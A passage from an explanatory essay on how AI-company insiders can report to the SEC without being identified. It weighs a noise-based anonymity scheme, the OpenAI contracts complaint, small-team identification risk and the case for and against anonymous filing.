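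The simplest way to do this is for the auditor to sometimes ignore the reports and pick a company at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this is nearly useless. With ten companies and δ at 0.1, the auditor would have to pick at random at least 89% of the time and would miss the company with the most reports at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if every pick were random. Their method adds random noise to the running count of reports about each company. When one company has many more reports than the others, its lead exceeds the noise and the auditor usually picks it, while any single report remains deniable.

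The limit on what the company can infer from one report also limits how much that report can influence the auditor. At δ of 0.1, Hanna's tip could raise the chance of an audit by at most ten percentage points. A scheme like this suits problems that dozens of employees report, but only eight people know about hers. Richter and Kusner also warn that their guarantee doesn't cover leaks through access logs or overly narrow audits, which are the main dangers in a small team. They tested the method only in simulations, and the SEC doesn't choose its investigations this way.

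### Contracts that hundreds signed, and results that eight people saw

The OpenAI complaint avoided most of these problems because its main evidence was a set of contracts. If 500 people signed similar agreements and the company suspected them equally, each would have a 0.2% chance of being the source. Even if ten of the 500 had publicly criticised the company, and it thought critics were five times as likely to report, each critic's chance would be 5/540, or about 0.9%.

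The documents also showed the contract's terms directly, so nobody had to explain how they knew them, and the SEC could ask for every version without hinting at a source. Paraphrase and careful timing would have added little protection. The clients could still have narrowed the list of possible sources by accident, for example by attaching a version that the company gave to only a few departing executives.

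An insider with evidence about a model is rarely one of many people who have seen it. Test results, incident reports and drafts of investor documents pass through small teams, and the more serious the result, the fewer people the company may allow to see it. Contracts are easy to report safely, but reporting them leads to modest penalties, and they don't show whether a model is dangerous.

An insider such as Hanna, who knows of both an unlawful contract and a failed test, could report them separately. The contract tip is safe to file in full. If it leads to an investigation, SEC staff may interview people about what else the contract kept them from reporting, and Hanna could answer questions about the test as one witness among many. But staff might not ask, and if somebody else reports the test first, she may lose the award for it.

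### Whether anonymous filing is the safest route

Stephen Kohn, the OpenAI clients' lawyer, thinks AI insiders are safest filing an anonymous and confidential complaint with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to Whistleblower Network News. Kohn earns a living from such cases and the website is close to his firm, but his advice is well founded because most other ways of speaking up are worse for secrecy. An internal complaint goes directly to the employer, as Menendez found. A journalist owes the source no statutory duty of confidentiality, and a tip filed under the client's own name creates another record that SEC staff could mishandle.

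Other whistleblower lawyers are more cautious. MoloLamken's *Can SEC whistleblowers remain anonymous?* warns that the government may be able to identify the source from the information itself, and may need the source to testify if it brings a case. Both risks grow as the team shrinks. If only two engineers heard the chief executive say that the result should stay out of the presentation, the SEC may have no case unless one of them testifies, whereas a memo read by 60 people provides 60 possible witnesses.

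Anonymous filing also slows the work with investigators and makes retaliation harder to prove. Hiding the name from the SEC achieves little for an employee who has already objected in writing and whom everyone will suspect. Such a person might do better to file under their own name and work closely with investigators, although they can't undo that choice, whereas an anonymous filer can still come forward later.

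Kohn is right if "safest" means the best of the available ways to report. Anonymous filing prevents any leak that depends on the SEC knowing the client's name, and it usually costs the client nothing up front. But the advice misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the employer won't find out. In Hanna's case, the employer would put the probability that she was the reporter at about 42% even if counsel drafted perfectly and the SEC quoted nothing. The quotation adds about 20 percentage points, a risk she might reasonably accept if the exact words are what persuades the SEC to open a case. Before she signs the form, she and her lawyer should plan for her manager asking whether she was the reporter.
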